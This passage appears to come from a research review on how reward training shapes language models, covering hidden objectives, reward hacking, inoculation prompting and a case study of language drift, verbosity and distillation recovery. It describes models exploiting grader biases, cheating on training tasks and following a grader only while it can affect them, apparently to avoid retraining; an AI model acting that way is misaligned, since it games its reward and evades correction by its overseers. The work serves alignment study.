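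The test also cannot distinguish a policy that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both follow the grader while it monitors them, but the second has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect that other goal.

### Exploiting biases that no one rewarded

A policy that pursues a high score should use whatever it learns about its grader, including facts that never earned it any reward. Marks and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Like Højmark and colleagues, they used invented documents to change what a model believed. The documents described biases of reward models. They trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had only read about.

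Suppose the documents describe a reward model that overrates both bulleted lists and answers that end with a proverb, and training rewards only the lists. A model that has learned a habit will write more lists, while one that has learned to aim for a high score will also start ending answers with proverbs. Training never rewarded the proverbs, so the reinforcement of individual answers, which explains most inherited errors, can't explain them.

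In this case, a bias can pass from a reward model to a policy through text about the reward model, even if it appears in none of the training scores. A developer who removes a known bias from the scores may therefore still find it in a policy trained on text about it. But because Marks and colleagues set out to create a model with a hidden objective, their result shows how such an objective generalizes and leaves open how often ordinary training produces one.

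### How the framing of a hack changes what spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after models learned to cheat on training tasks (reward hacking), they became more likely to behave badly on prompts quite unlike those tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest this happens because such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

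MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread by changing how the training prompts presented the hack, while keeping the reward for it the same. In this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, the prompt asks for or permits the behavior that training is going to reward anyway. A model that takes the shortcut is then following the developers' instructions rather than cheating them.

Two copies of a model can receive the same reward for the same action and learn different things from it. The action fits a disposition to ignore what people want when that earns reward in the first copy, and a disposition to do what the prompt allows in the second. The second disposition does less harm in other situations. The ideal-policy formula can't predict this difference because it treats each prompt separately.

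Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, says the technique is meant to attribute the hack to instruction-following instead of reward-seeking, so that training strengthens instruction-following. Puria doubts that anyone can yet tell in advance whether this has worked. Training might still strengthen reward-seeking but tie it to features of the environments where developers used the special prompt. The policy would then look well behaved in most tests but seek reward in settings that resemble those environments. Højmark and colleagues also call the technique a partial remedy that can still generalize badly.

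The same uncertainty affects other attempts to shape a policy's motives. One proposal is to remove information about graders from a model's training data so that the model has less to exploit. Puria would probably support removing details of specific training environments and tests, but is wary of removing general knowledge about how graders work. According to Puria, current models tend to satisfy the literal criteria of automated graders, but try harder to understand what a person wants when a person is judging them. To make this distinction, a model must know which kind of judge it faces. Without that knowledge, it might keep the literal-minded behavior, because it is so well rewarded, and extend it to work for people. Puria presents this as one possible scenario, not the most likely one.

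### Habits that no reward protects

Training on rewards can also remove good behavior that nobody thought to score. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases from Gnani.AI, a company that adapted an open model to English and eight Indian languages. Before reinforcement learning, the model nearly always answered in the language of the question. The developers then trained it on four kinds of automatically checked task, none of which rewarded the choice of language. On a test with questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent.

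The model probably kept most of its ability to read these languages. When it answered in the right script, it was correct about twice as often as before, although these may have been the easier questions. English answers earned 0.17 more reward on average than answers in other languages, mostly on tasks that required structured output or office tools. Under the covariance condition that governs sycophancy, a habit becomes rarer whenever answers that show it score lower, even if the reasons are unrelated to the habit.

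A change of convention can also look like a gain in ability. The same model's accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0 to 85.8 percent, mostly because it more often put its final answer in a box, where the grader looks for it. That difference alone was enough to reproduce 94 percent of the gain, and accuracy among boxed answers hardly changed.

Raj and colleagues trained a separate, unreleased version with an added reward for using the right language, a task in following instructions in Indian languages, and a penalty for repetition. Its score on one test of following such instructions rose from 40.5 to 60.0, whereas the released model's had fallen to 33.1. They made these changes together, so the gain can't be attributed to the language reward alone. The new version also developed a tendency to make only one tool call per turn.

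They then used this version to study training with a judge, which can reward open-ended answers that no program can check. The judge, a language model with 26 billion parameters, compared two answers in writing. Training against it raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and by 8.8 points on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

But the policy also became wordier. On tests that require a short phrase copied from a passage, it now wrapped the phrase in a sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. These tests use the F1 score, which combines the share of the correct words that the answer includes with the share of the answer's words that are correct. If the policy gives a two-word correct answer in a 14-word sentence, the first share is 100 percent, the second is 14 percent, and F1 is 25 percent. Scores on these tests fell by 24 to 38 points, even though the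 policy's answers included the right phrase about as often as before.

The damage to translation was more serious. When the policy had to translate into English, the share of its output in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 percent, often because it copied the original text. Copying leaves the reader without a translation, whereas a reader can still find a short answer inside a sentence.

The first attempts to preserve the policy's existing behavior created new problems. The judge had no access to the policy's private reasoning, so nothing controlled its length. A bonus for the shortest reasoning cut the average from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score for the answers went up. Penalizing deviations from a target length in either direction still shortened the reasoning by 60 percent and lowered competition mathematics scores by more than 25 points. The researchers finally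 penalized only the length beyond a generous limit.

Mixing in automatically checked tasks also failed. The researchers planned to use the judge for 70 percent of the prompts and a checker for 30 percent. But the training procedure discarded 35 to 49 percent of the checked groups of answers, because the answers in each of those groups all passed or all failed. Discarding 42 percent shrinks the checked share from 30 parts to about 17 while leaving the judge's 70 parts intact, so the actual mixture was about 80 to 20.

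On-policy distillation worked better. The student was the judge-trained policy, and the teacher was the version from just before judge training, which still had the lost habits. The teacher supplied probabilities for the 64 most likely tokens at each position of the student's answers. This recovered 81 percent of the loss across six benchmarks where scores had dropped. For the four tests that ask for short phrases, the table compares on-policy distillation with two methods that need less compute. One averages the weights of the two models, and the other moves the weights further in the direction judge training had taken them.

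| Test | F1 points lost | Recovered by distillation | Recovered by averaging | Recovered by moving further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, English | 38.3 | 75% | 66% | −61% |
| XQuAD, Indian languages | 32.8 | 90% | 32% | −25% |
| IndicQA | 24.5 | 74% | 21% | −24% |
| XorQA, Indian languages | 24.5 | 99% | 46% | −35% |

The roughly 30,000 distillation prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no translation or questions about passages. The habits therefore returned through training on unrelated tasks, much as a preference for an animal can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. The student had started judge training as an exact copy of the teacher and still shared its architecture, which made this easier. Because the teacher's probabilities covered every token, they could restore habits that nobody had listed, whereas rewarding each lost habit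 would have required the developers to identify it first.

The student kept the whole gain on the broad knowledge test, about three quarters of the gains in programming and mathematics, and a third of the gain on a set of graduate-level science questions. It kept far more than the student in Li and colleagues' experiment, where distillation from an earlier checkpoint erased nearly everything the student had learned from rewards. The amount of distillation or the kind of reward training could explain the difference.

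Distillation also worsened behavior that had not needed improvement. Instruction-following scores fell by 2.6 points in English and 1.9 points on a translated version of the test. Scores on school mathematics in Indian languages fell by 4.8 points. On some tasks, the student also left more answers empty or unfinished.
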